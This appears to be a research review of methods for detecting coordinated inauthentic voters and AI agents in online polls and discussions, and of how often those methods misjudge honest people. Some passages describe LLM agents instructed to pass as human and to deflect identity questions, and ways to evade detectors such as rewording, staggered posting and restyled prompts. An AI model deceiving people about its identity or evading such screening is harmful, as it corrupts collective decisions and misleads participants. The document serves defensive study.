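correlation between two boosters = [*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*) − *b*²] / (1 − *b*²)

correlation between a booster and an authentic voter = 0.27(1 − *q*) / √[0.91(1 − *b*²)]

The last column of the table gives the expected distance between the centres of the two groups on the plot, for 100 boosters and 100 authentic voters.

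| Cue present in | Two boosters | Booster and authentic voter | Two authentic voters | Distance on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of rounds | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| 50% of rounds | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| 10% of rounds | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

Over the simulation's 500 rounds, a measured correlation typically differs from its true value by 0.04 to 0.07. When boosters act on their cue in 75% of rounds, the gap between 0.50 and 0.13 is several times this error. When they act in 10% of rounds, all three correlations are within 0.06 of one another, so nobody could identify a booster from a single pair.

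The plot does better than this because it combines many pairs. Each booster is slightly closer to 99 other boosters than to 100 authentic voters, and averaging cancels much of the sampling error. At a cue probability of 10%, the two groups are only 0.7 apart, but individual voters scatter by only about 0.1 along the axis that separates them. A large block can therefore remain visible even if it votes honestly in nine rounds out of ten. Spotting the block is harder in the full simulated population, where the two dimensions have to represent ten types of voter.

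Almost all of the boosters' signal comes from bad posts, since everyone tends to upvote the good ones. On bad posts alone, with the same cue probability of 10%, two boosters' votes have a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0 for two authentic voters. An organiser who knew which posts were bad could use this much clearer contrast. Jahn and colleagues assume that quality is known, but they use it to label the groups, not to form them.

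### When sincere agreement looks like coordination

Fans who sincerely believe that everything from a certain source is good would upvote its posts and judge all others on their merits. Boosters whose cue is the same source would produce the same table of votes. No clustering method can tell the two groups apart, however many rounds it has, because identical votes give identical correlations and identical points on the plot. Only information from outside the table, such as who owns the accounts, could help.

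Honest voters can vote more alike than coordinated ones. In this simulation, the votes of two honest voters with a competence of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the most active boosters. A high correlation is therefore suspicious only if it exceeds what honest voting would produce, which depends on how easy the questions are.

Honest votes also become more alike when voters share an influence, such as a misleading report that many of them trust. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) models such an influence as a public signal that reaches voters shortly before they vote and changes their competence.

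Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may censor people because their votes happen to correlate with those of inauthentic accounts. They also note that researchers have applied similar techniques to roll-call votes in the US Congress, where the resulting plots indicate party position. Such a plot looks the same whether party members vote together out of shared conviction or on instructions from their leaders.

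Real likes raise a further problem, because most people react to very few posts. Jahn and Rendsvig (2023), in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, collected 30 days of likes under the main hashtag for Danish politics, covering 13,243 tweets and 47,714 users. They grouped users who had liked exactly the same tweets. The accounts behind likes that the researchers had bought formed separate groups, but there were many other groups. Fifty groups of at least 50 users contained 27% of all users, and the largest had 3,217.

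The researchers consider such large groups unlikely to arise naturally, though they accept that correlation does not prove coordination. Their calculation treats each additional matching user as a separate coincidence. But most users in the large groups had liked only one tweet, and all users whose only like is the same tweet match each other. A group of 3,217 may therefore just be people who liked the same popular tweet.

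### Comparing similarity with what chance would produce

One response is to calculate how similar two accounts would be if they acted independently, since very active accounts will share many popular items by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, shuffled the posts, hashtags and links that accounts had shared, while approximately preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In the shuffled data, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500.

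Accounting for how active the accounts are changes which pairs look suspicious. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold would treat them alike. But a similarity that high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and over 90% of the time for the more active pair.

The correction helps only partly. Across nine influence operations, the best version ranked a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 75% of the time. Results ranged from perfect separation for one Venezuelan campaign to worse than chance for one Iranian campaign. The shuffling ignores topics and communities, and Silva and colleagues warn that the remaining overlap may reflect shared interests.

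In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) study when a coordinated group can be detected at all. They score every pair of accounts by how closely their actions coincide in time, and treat a coordinated group as a block of raised scores within a large table. By their formulas, the fast tests they analyse can detect a group of 100 among 1,000 accounts if its pairs score on average 0.14 standard deviations above independent pairs, but for a group of 20 the average must be about 1.7 standard deviations above. These limits assume that the scores of different pairs are independent, so they can't be applied directly to correlations between votes.

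They also searched for groups in data from 26 known influence operations, taking each type of activity separately. The search nearly always found a group that was more tightly connected than chance would explain, but often the group was not the influence operation. Under one definition of chance, the theory predicted that detection would be impossible in 51 of these data sets. The search still found a statistically significant group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. When the researchers combined all seven types of activity, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical flagged group belonged to the operation.

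Requiring statistical significance does little to protect sincere people from being excluded. A significant result shows that the accounts in a group are not behaving independently, which is also true of people who follow the same news or support the same team.

### Tests with AI agents

AI agents can produce similar behaviour without anyone telling them how to coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, all driven by language models. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The researchers measured how similar agents were in which posts they re-shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity between campaign agents was 0.28 when they did not know who their teammates were, 0.31 when they did, and 0.35 when they also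 regularly agreed on a strategy. For ordinary agents it was 0.11.

A shared goal was enough to leave a detectable pattern, which is encouraging for screening, but these agents had no instructions to avoid detection. The baseline of 0.11 also covers both supporters and opponents of the campaign's message, so it does not show how similar the ordinary supporters were to one another. An organiser would need to know that to avoid excluding ordinary supporters along with the agents.

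Some agents already online coordinate much less subtly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of them. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted an identical message about a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. The 13.7% figure is a loose estimate because one of the signs was an agent replying to its own posts, which does not show that its operator controls other agents.

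*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports the most demanding test. It used a language model to write campaigns for groups of 5 to 20 invented channels on the messaging platform Telegram, and inserted the campaigns into real data from up to 195 channels. Detectors based on identical text failed once each channel reworded the message, and those based on simultaneous posting failed once the channels spread their posts over six hours. A detector based on similarity of meaning, which also works across languages, still found every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day.

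Campaigns that posted once a day were much harder to find. The boosters face the same trade-off when they act on their cue less often. In the hardest version, each channel reworded a vague claim in its own style, and on average fewer than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign's channels wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real ones.

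The rate of these errors varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of channels about alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these categories contain only a few channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels resembling one another because they relay the same sources. They count all the real channels as ordinary, although nobody knows whether some of them coordinate.

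The researchers then replaced the real channels with 100 simulated ones, also run by a language model, and replayed the real posts of 20 official channels alongside them. The ordinary simulated channels were so alike that their typical coordination score was about 40 times higher than that of the real channels, and detection collapsed. To catch 80% of the campaign, the meaning-based detector had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels. If many honest participants in a poll or discussion let similar models write or decide for them, a hostile block could become just as hard to pick out.

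In each of two runs of the simulation, 15 ordinary channels repeated the campaign's message in their own words after it had appeared in the network. The detector flagged 11 of these 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. The numbers are small and the channels were not people, but a person persuaded by a campaign would leave the same kind of trace.

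## Deciding which groups are inauthentic, and how often that went wrong in simulation

After an algorithm sorts voters into groups, the organiser must decide which groups to exclude. The organiser can't decide by size, because a hostile group may be larger than the honest one. Jahn and colleagues therefore use information that the clustering did not, namely whether each past post was actually good. They keep the groups whose votes help predict this and label the rest inauthentic.

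### Labelling groups with a regression

The software first averages each group's votes in each round. With four groups and 500 rounds, this gives four numbers for each of 500 posts. A logistic regression then uses these averages to estimate the probability that a post is good:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>k</sub>*m*<sub>k</sub>)</sup>)

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is the average vote of group *j*, and the coefficient β<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly that average affects the estimate. If the coefficient is zero, the group has no effect on the estimate.

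An ordinary regression almost never produces a coefficient of exactly zero, so the researchers add a lasso penalty. The software chooses the coefficients that minimise

−log *L* + λ(|β<sub>1</sub>| + … + |β<sub>k</sub>|)

where *L* is the likelihood of the data and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each coefficient now has a cost proportional to its size, and it stays at zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than it costs. The main alternative, ridge regression, penalises the square of each coefficient. Squares cost almost nothing near zero, so ridge regression makes coefficients smaller but does not remove them.

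The classifier labels every voter in a group with a zero coefficient "inauthentic" and everyone else "authentic". This use of regression is unusual because the organiser already knows which posts were good and only wants to see which groups have nonzero coefficients.

### Why the lasso can discard honest voters

A group gets a zero coefficient when it adds too little to what the other groups already provide, so even a group that votes well can get one. Under the simulation's settings, the average vote of 100 authentic voters has a correlation of about 0.99 with the quality of the post. For 100 boosters, the correlation is 0.32 at low noise, 0.51 at medium noise and 0.86 at high noise. The boosters at high noise might pass if the organiser tested each group separately, but the lasso can still discard them because the authentic group's average makes theirs nearly redundant.

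Honest voters can become redundant in the same way. Suppose the clustering splits them into two groups of 50. Each group's average has a correlation of about 0.98 with quality, so adding the second group to a model that already includes the first barely improves its predictions. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes that when several predictors are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one or a few at random and shrink the rest to zero. Half of the honest voters could lose their votes this way even though they behaved no differently from the other half.

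Such a split is bound to occur if all the voters are honest, because the procedure always creates at least two groups. Jahn and colleagues tested their classifiers only on populations that contained inauthentic voters, so their results do not show how many people the procedure would exclude if nobody had manipulated the vote.

The rule also treats positive and negative coefficients alike. A group that reliably votes against the truth is as informative as one that reliably votes for it, so it could receive a large negative coefficient and be labelled "authentic". The two-way distorters come close to this at low noise, where they vote against their beliefs in 90% of rounds. In the simulation, the mixture model caught all of them and k-means missed 24%, a smaller share than for any other type of booster or distorter. An organiser could screen out groups that reliably vote against the truth by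 also excluding those with negative coefficients.

### Four labels out of five

The groups and their labels depend partly on which rounds are in the data. To reduce this effect, the researchers repeat the whole analysis on five data sets of 500 rounds each, drawn at random with replacement, so some rounds appear more than once in a data set and others not at all. A voter counts as authentic only if labeled authentic in at least four of the five analyses.

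This rule is stricter than a simple majority. The table shows a voter's chance of passing if the five labels were independent.

| Chance of an "authentic" label in each analysis | Passes with at least 3 of 5 | Passes with at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

The labels are not actually independent, because all five data sets come from the same votes, so the effect is probably smaller. Jahn and colleagues call four out of five a pragmatic choice. They note that a simple majority would keep more voters, while requiring 19 out of 20 would take much longer to compute.

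Statisticians have combined resampling with the lasso before. *Bolasso* (2008) keeps a variable only if the lasso selects it in every resample. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) uses repeated subsamples to limit the number of variables selected by mistake. In screening, selecting a group by mistake means counting inauthentic voters. The four-of-five rule therefore guards against false negatives, but it can exclude honest voters whose group changes label from one analysis to the next. The rule also lacks the mathematical guarantees of stability selection, which apply to a fixed list of variables, because the groups here change with each resample.

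### The need for known answers

To label the groups, the organiser has to know which past posts were good. This is realistic for factual questions that someone has since checked and for forecasts of events that have since happened. Jahn and colleagues allow for some error in observing quality, but assume that voters and organisers agree on what quality means and who should judge it.

A vote on preferences does not meet this condition. If residents are voting on whether to close a street to cars, the regression has no correct answer to predict. An organiser who used their own opinion instead would exclude residents for disagreeing with it. Jahn and colleagues note that defining quality by the principles of journalism could marginalise sympathisers of Alex Jones and InfoWars, and that defining it by the ideals of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in the 1970s could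 marginalise sympathisers of the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group. They recommend publishing the definition, telling users when their votes have been excluded and letting them appeal. Operators of fake accounts could appeal too, but appealing for a large network would take time and money.

Even among factual questions, those with known answers may be the wrong ones to learn from. In the simulation, the quality of every post is known, including the posts that boosters and distorters act on. A real operator could have the accounts vote honestly on anything an organiser is likely to check and give the cue only on questions that nobody can settle. The accounts would then have an excellent record on the questions used to label them.

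### Other ways to anchor the labels

The organiser can limit this problem by choosing which items to check only after everyone has voted. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a setting in which many people rate items and some may be colluding. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, they form a group that roughly agrees on which items are better, and there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The organiser personally rates a few randomly chosen items and picks the group that agrees best with these ratings.

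The number of items the organiser has to rate does not grow with the number of raters, but halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples it. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the organiser cannot skip this step, because attackers could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, and the votes alone could not show which group was genuine. The mathematical proofs of these results assume that reliable raters make independent errors and rank the items much as the organiser would, so the method is no better suited to votes on preferences.

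*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of data, using a small trusted sample instead of the organiser's ratings. Without such a sample, its methods can still produce a short list of candidate answers that includes a good one. Similarly, an organiser who cannot tell which group is authentic could publish the result for each large group.

Answers from verified people can serve as a baseline when there are no correct answers to check against. In *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, the survey firm SSRS gives the same questionnaire to its panel of randomly recruited people and to volunteers recruited openly online. An algorithm learns which combinations of answers are normal in the panel and scores every respondent by how unusual their answers are. The firm then removes volunteers whose answers are more unusual than those of 99% of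 the panel.

In one survey, about 7% of volunteers said they received worker's compensation, Social Security and food assistance, a combination that almost nobody in the United States has. After the removals, this fell to about 3%. Training the algorithm on the volunteers alone worked much worse, because false respondents do not look unusual if there are enough of them. The method assumes that sincere volunteers answer like panel members, so it may remove people with rare but genuine views. It would also miss an AI agent that gives typical answers.

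Ilagan and Falk (2022), in *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions*, use data from known humans and simulated bots to detect bots in opinion questionnaires. They measure, for example, how closely each respondent's answers follow the average answers of known humans. They fit one bell-shaped distribution to the humans' measurements and another to the bots', then estimate what mixture of the two would produce the sample being screened. With 400 known humans, the method was at least 95% accurate whether bots made up 5% or 95% of the sample.

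Those bots chose their answers at random, with each option equally likely. When the bots in the sample instead favoured the middle option, accuracy stayed at 80% or more, but adding more known humans no longer reliably improved it. An AI agent that reads the questions would differ from the simulated bots far more than these middle-favouring bots did. It is also unclear how closely known fakes resemble unknown ones when the known fakes are purchased likes or campaigns planted by researchers, such as those of Antonakaki and Ioannidis.

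Organisers can also use accounts that a platform has already identified as inauthentic. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) compared its groups with labelled data from a Russian influence operation and found that the large groups consisted almost entirely of either campaign accounts or ordinary ones, so a few labels would have been enough to classify them. But this approach repeats the platform's mistakes, and as Silva and colleagues point out, platform labels do not show which accounts coordinated directly with each other.

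Whatever the anchor, the organiser can check the labels against separate evidence. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, warn that even clearly separated groups may not reflect the behaviour researchers name them after. They used a mixture model to divide respondents to a personality questionnaire into attentive and careless groups. The labels were fairly consistent across the questionnaire's five parts and differed between recruitment platforms in the expected direction. On one part, the model classified 47% of Amazon Mechanical Turk respondents as attentive, compared with 88% of Prolific respondents. But the correlation between the model's results and the number of attention checks a person passed was only 0.11 to 0.20. The team considers the labels well supported, but a correlation this weak would be poor grounds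 for removing someone's vote.

### Error rates in the mixed population

The hardest test for Jahn and colleagues' classifiers is the mixed population of 100 authentic and 900 inauthentic voters. The table gives average error rates and, in brackets, their standard deviations in percentage points.

| | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model: authentic voters excluded | 4% (4) | 11% (13) | 50% (26) |
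| Mixture model: inauthentic voters admitted | 3% (3) | 4% (4) | 35% (17) |
| K-means: authentic voters excluded | 20% (40) | 7% (17) | 31% (29) |
| K-means: inauthentic voters admitted | 43% (28) | 48% (12) | 56% (16) |

The mixture model works well as long as the inauthentic voters act on their cues at least half the time. At high noise, it excludes half of the honest voters and 65% of the inauthentic ones, so it is only moderately better than excluding voters at random. K-means admits more than 40% of inauthentic voters at every noise level.

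Some averages come from very uneven results. At low noise, k-means excludes 20% of authentic voters on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points. That is the largest standard deviation possible for percentages with an average of 20, and it arises only when every value is either 0 or 100. In about one run in five, k-means must therefore have excluded practically all authentic voters, and in the other runs practically none. An organiser who screens a single poll would get one of these two outcomes. This happens because the classifier labels whole groups, so a single wrong label removes everyone in the group.

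### Populations with one inauthentic type

Both methods were much better at keeping authentic voters when 100 of them faced 100 inauthentic voters of a single type. The mixture model never excluded more than 9% of authentic voters on average, and k-means never more than 5%. The table shows how many inauthentic voters they admitted.

| Inauthentic type | Method | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
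|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | Mixture model | 13% (0) | 13% (0) | 13% (0.2) |
| Boosters | K-means | 13% (0) | 13% (0.3) | 13% (1) |
| Distorters | Mixture model | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Distorters | K-means | 5% (6) | 5% (6) | 44% (41) |
| Lone wolves | Mixture model | 0% (0) | 3% (12) | 81% (11) |
| Lone wolves | K-means | 0% (0.1) | 6% (11) | 97% (7) |

Oddly, both methods miss about 13 in 100 boosters at every noise level, with almost no variation between runs, even though all boosters follow the same rule. Sampling error would vary more, so the cause may be in the procedure or its code.

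Both methods admit most lone wolves at high noise, but these voters vote against their beliefs in only about 3.5% of rounds, or 18 times in 500. Jahn and colleagues suggest that real users also sometimes vote insincerely and should not lose their votes for it.

The share of honest voters who are excluded depends heavily on who else is voting. At high noise, the mixture model excludes 1% of honest voters when the only other voters are boosters, but 50% in the mixed population, even though the honest voters behave identically in both cases. A real organiser would not know how many kinds of inauthentic voter were present, and so could not tell which error rate to expect.

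### The effect of more data

With 250 rounds instead of 500, the mixture model still caught every booster and distorter in the mixed population at low noise. K-means got worse, admitting 56% of upvoting boosters, up from 44%, and 68% of upvoting distorters, up from 54%.

Collecting more data had mixed results at high noise. The next table shows the share of each type that the mixture model excluded from the mixed population. The three inauthentic types are the versions that upvote on cue.

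| | 500 rounds | 750 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic voters | 50% | 67% | 73% |
| Boosters | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| Distorters | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| Lone wolves | 46% | 64% | 67% |

With a longer voting record, the model caught more hidden voters but also excluded many more authentic ones. Only boosters stood out clearly from authentic voters. The model excluded distorters about as often as authentic voters, and lone wolves slightly less often. For these two types, the extra data made the procedure stricter but no better at telling them from authentic voters. K-means also excluded more authentic voters as the record grew, from 31% with 500 rounds to 48% with 750 and 54% with 1,000. This may be because more data splits authentic voters into several finer groups, some of which the lasso discards.

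Having more authentic voters reduced the share wrongly excluded, except at high noise. When the researchers raised the number of authentic voters from 100 to 1,000, the share that k-means excluded fell from 20% to zero at low noise and from 7% to 1% at medium noise. The share that the mixture model excluded fell from 4% to 1% at low noise and from 11% to 1% at medium noise. At high noise, even with 1,000 authentic voters, k-means excluded 31% of them and the mixture model excluded 47%.

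### Why there is no ROC curve

Studies of classifiers usually include a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers score every case and then, for each possible threshold score, plot the share of guilty cases caught against the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged. The area under the curve summarises how well the score separates guilty cases from innocent ones.

Jahn and colleagues consider such a curve inapplicable to their method. Their regression predicts the quality of posts, so a curve based on its output would show how well the groups' votes identify good posts, not how well the procedure identifies inauthentic voters. The procedure gives each voter a yes-or-no label and no score, so the researchers report the two error rates separately.

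They could still have drawn a rough curve of one error rate against the other. Each voter receives between 0 and 5 "authentic" labels across the five analyses, so changing how many labels a voter needs to count as authentic would give several points on the curve. Varying the strength of the lasso penalty would add more. The curve would have shown directly whether the procedure separates honest from inauthentic voters better with 1,000 rounds than with 500, or just excludes more of both.

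## Telling AI participants from people by what they write

When a group talks before it votes, the organiser has each participant's messages as well as their vote. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and software could identify AI agents from the same conversations. The people did little better than guessing, while the software was almost always right.

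The researchers recruited 786 people online and placed them in 471 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items salvaged from a plane crash by their value for winter survival, deciding whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or inventing a film plot about artificial general intelligence. Nobody told the participants that some teammates might be AI.

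The agents were told to pass as human, write no more than 20 words at a time, make small spelling mistakes and deflect if anyone asked whether they were an AI. About half were supportive and half contrarian. Each agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted after about half of those checks, which made its timing less regular.

### What the other participants noticed

After the chat, participants labelled each teammate "AI", "human" or "not sure", giving 1,572 judgements.

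| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

People called AI teammates "AI" only slightly more often than they did human ones. The researchers summarise this with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which shows how well judges can tell two groups apart, regardless of how suspicious they are in general:

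d′ = *z*(share of AIs called AI) − *z*(share of humans called AI)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, whether they call almost everyone AI or almost no one. A judge with a d′ of 1 could catch 69% of AIs while mistaking 31% of humans for AI, and one with a d′ of 3 could catch 93% while mistaking 7%. The participants' d′ was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Leaving out the "not sure" answers barely changes the d′.

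Accusations from other participants would therefore be a poor basis for screening. If each "AI" judgement had taken away the teammate's vote, 53% of the judgements would have taken it from a real person.

Participants also looked for the wrong signs. "Fast" was among the most distinctive words in their explanations for calling someone AI, whether or not they were right. Yet in groups with two people and one agent, response times did not reliably distinguish the agent. Participants were less likely to suspect teammates with a conversational style, although the agents were more conversational than the humans.

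Knowing more about AI made no clear difference to how well participants spotted agents. A few may still have been good at it, but each person made only two judgements, which is too few to identify them.

### What the classifier noticed

Yan and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a participant was an AI. It used ten features of each participant's messages, including word choice, emotional tone and response time. The main test covered 149 groups that each contained two humans and one agent.

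The researchers tested the classifier using cross-validation by groups. They divided the groups into several batches, trained the classifier on all but one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every batch had served as the test. They kept each group in a single batch because teammates discuss the same things and respond to one another. If one member's messages were in the training data and a teammate's were in the test data, the classifier might recognise the conversation instead of the AI.

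The classifier's AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen AI had a 98.3% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for AIs and humans, the classifier's AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 3, and the participants' d′ of 0.117 corresponds to an AUC of 0.53.

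When the classifier picked the most suspicious member of each group, it chose the AI in 95.3% of groups, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. When it used only the wording, without response times, it chose the AI in 96.6% of groups, and the AUC was practically unchanged.

Most of the information that distinguished agents from people came from four features of their wording. Agents used fewer function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "it"), and their writing was more positive in tone, more conversational and somewhat more varied in vocabulary. Conversational style had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a teammate was an AI by about 11. This may be partly because the agents' instructions required casual language in at least 90% of messages, which may have made them write more casually than people do.

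Picking one AI from each group is easier than screening a real discussion, where the organiser doesn't know how many agents there are and so needs a threshold for flagging participants. The AUC alone does not determine the error rates at that threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people would catch about 91% of the agents, and one that wrongly flags 1% would catch about 75%.

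### When people know that AIs may be present

People did better in an experiment where their only goal was to identify the humans. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 AI agents built on four open models chatted in rooms of four for three minutes, with no set topic. Each then named the participants they thought were human.

The people's reported accuracy was 72%, but it is unclear what this figure measures. According to the paper, an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, so a random answer would be right 12.5% of the time. However, the paper also gives a separate accuracy for each language model, from 64% to 74%, which makes more sense if the researchers scored each identification separately.

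On that second reading, 72% is less impressive, because someone who called every participant an AI would have scored the same. Most of the participants were AIs, and only half of those whom the judges picked as human really were, so the wrong picks cancelled out the correct ones. The judges still had some ability to tell humans from AIs. They recognised 66% of the humans and, by the same calculation, mistook only about a quarter of the AIs for humans. This gives a d′ of about 1, far higher than in the experiment with undisclosed agents.

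A warning alone does not seem to produce this improvement. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days. The consent form told all of them that AI agents might take part. In six of the threads, agents wrote about a third of the comments. The students then said whether they believed anyone in their discussion was an AI.

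| Discussion | Believed an AI was present |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 61% |
| Generic AI agents | 66% |
| AI agents with personas | 64% |

The differences are well within what chance would produce. The students were suspicious, but hardly more so when agents were present.

The 61% figure isn't directly comparable with the 27.6% of human teammates whom people wrongly called AI in the first experiment, because the students answered one question about a whole thread of about 24 participants. Suspecting a single person was enough for a "yes". If a student read comments from 23 others and had an independent 4% chance of suspecting each one, the chance of suspecting at least one would be 61%.

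Differences in the task may explain part of the contrast with the Turing Hotel. Participants there only had to work out who was human, and they could test one another with questions. The students were sharing memories of Thanksgiving, and the groups of three had a problem to solve.

The Turing Hotel's agents were also easier to spot. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the agents wrote more than three times as many and posted about 3.5 times as often. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents. Yan and colleagues had largely removed these clues by limiting message length, asking their agents to make mistakes and allowing no more than three messages in a row.

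Well-prompted agents can fool even people who are actively looking for an AI. Di Maio and colleagues describe earlier tests in which a judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time. Some models instructed to play a particular persona passed as human at least as often as the real people did. In a large online game called Human or Not?, players knew their partner might be a bot but identified bots correctly only 60% of the time.

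### When the agents change

The classifier scored an AUC of 0.983 on new conversations, but the agents in them followed the same two sets of instructions as the agents in the training data. Someone trying to swing a vote would write their own instructions and might use a different model.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) distinguishes three tests of whether a detector works beyond its training data. A cross-prompt test uses text written under new instructions, a cross-model test uses text from a new language model, and a cross-dataset test uses a new kind of text, such as news instead of scientific abstracts. Cross-validation by groups differs from all three. An organiser would need a classifier that passes all three tests at once.

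Classifiers similar to the one for group chats have struggled with such tests. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers on 30 features of essays, news and fiction. The classifiers had F1 scores of 95 to 97 out of 100 on new texts from the same collection. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are AI. They scored 67 to 77 on a second, more varied collection. Classifiers trained on the second collection scored 76 to 80 on new texts from it and 78 to 83 on the first, so varied training data may help.

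The drop occurs partly because a feature that suggests AI writing in one collection can suggest human writing in another. In the first collection, AI texts used a greater variety of words for their length than human texts did, but in the second they used slightly less variety. AI texts also contained fewer discourse markers, such as "however", in the first collection and more in the second. A classifier that learned either pattern from one collection would misjudge texts in the other. Varied vocabulary was also a sign of AI in the group chats, but it may not be reliable elsewhere.

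The researchers also tested text from models released after both collections had been assembled. The best classifier trained on the first collection caught most texts by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but failed on those by GPT-5.2. An average over several models would hide this failure, and an operator needs only one model that evades detection. *READER* (2026) reports that the accuracy of other detectors trained on labelled examples also "deteriorates sharply" when the subject area or the language model is new. These detectors did better when adapted to the target material. An organiser could therefore run trial discussions on the same topic with their own agents and train a detector on the messages, but those agents would not have an attacker's instructions.

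Changing a model's instructions can be enough to defeat a detector. In an experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), asking ChatGPT to revise college admission essays it had written in "literary language" cut the detection rates of seven detectors from as high as 100% to 13% or less.

Positive tone may be a more durable sign. In a separate simulation, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real Reddit discussions. Without a persona, the model's comments averaged 79 words, and people's averaged 34. With personas based on real users, the model's average fell to 36, but its comments were still more positive and less toxic than human ones. Showing the model up to 25 human comments beforehand made little difference. Comments on Moltbook, where agents run on various models, were even more positive.

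These are differences between averages, and the tone of individual discussions varied widely. A classifier that relied on tone would flag some people for being cheerful and polite, and an operator could evade it by instructing agents to be rude.

### Which people get flagged

The classifiers that Pudasaini and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 6% to 11% of human texts, even when the texts resembled the training data. At those error rates, if AI agents are rare, most of the participants flagged would be people.

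These errors may affect some groups more than others, and the best-known evidence concerns people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a 2023 experiment in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers but almost none by American eighth-graders. Word choice was at least part of the reason. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary, and far fewer of the non-native writers' essays after it made their vocabulary sound more native. A second-language writer could therefore avoid being wrongly flagged by having AI revise their vocabulary.

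More recent evidence shows that how often detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English writers produced between 2018 and 2022. It counted every flag as an error because the texts largely predate ChatGPT. The error rate ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether the detectors would wrongly flag them less often.

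Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The corrections raised one detector's error rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. More fluent English therefore doesn't always reduce a writer's risk of being misclassified, and an organiser can't assume that two detectors share the same bias.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for a similar bias in about 60,000 Reddit posts. An OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. After the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers used the forum to infer who was likely to be autistic. Some posts may have been AI-generated,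 and the detector dates from 2019.

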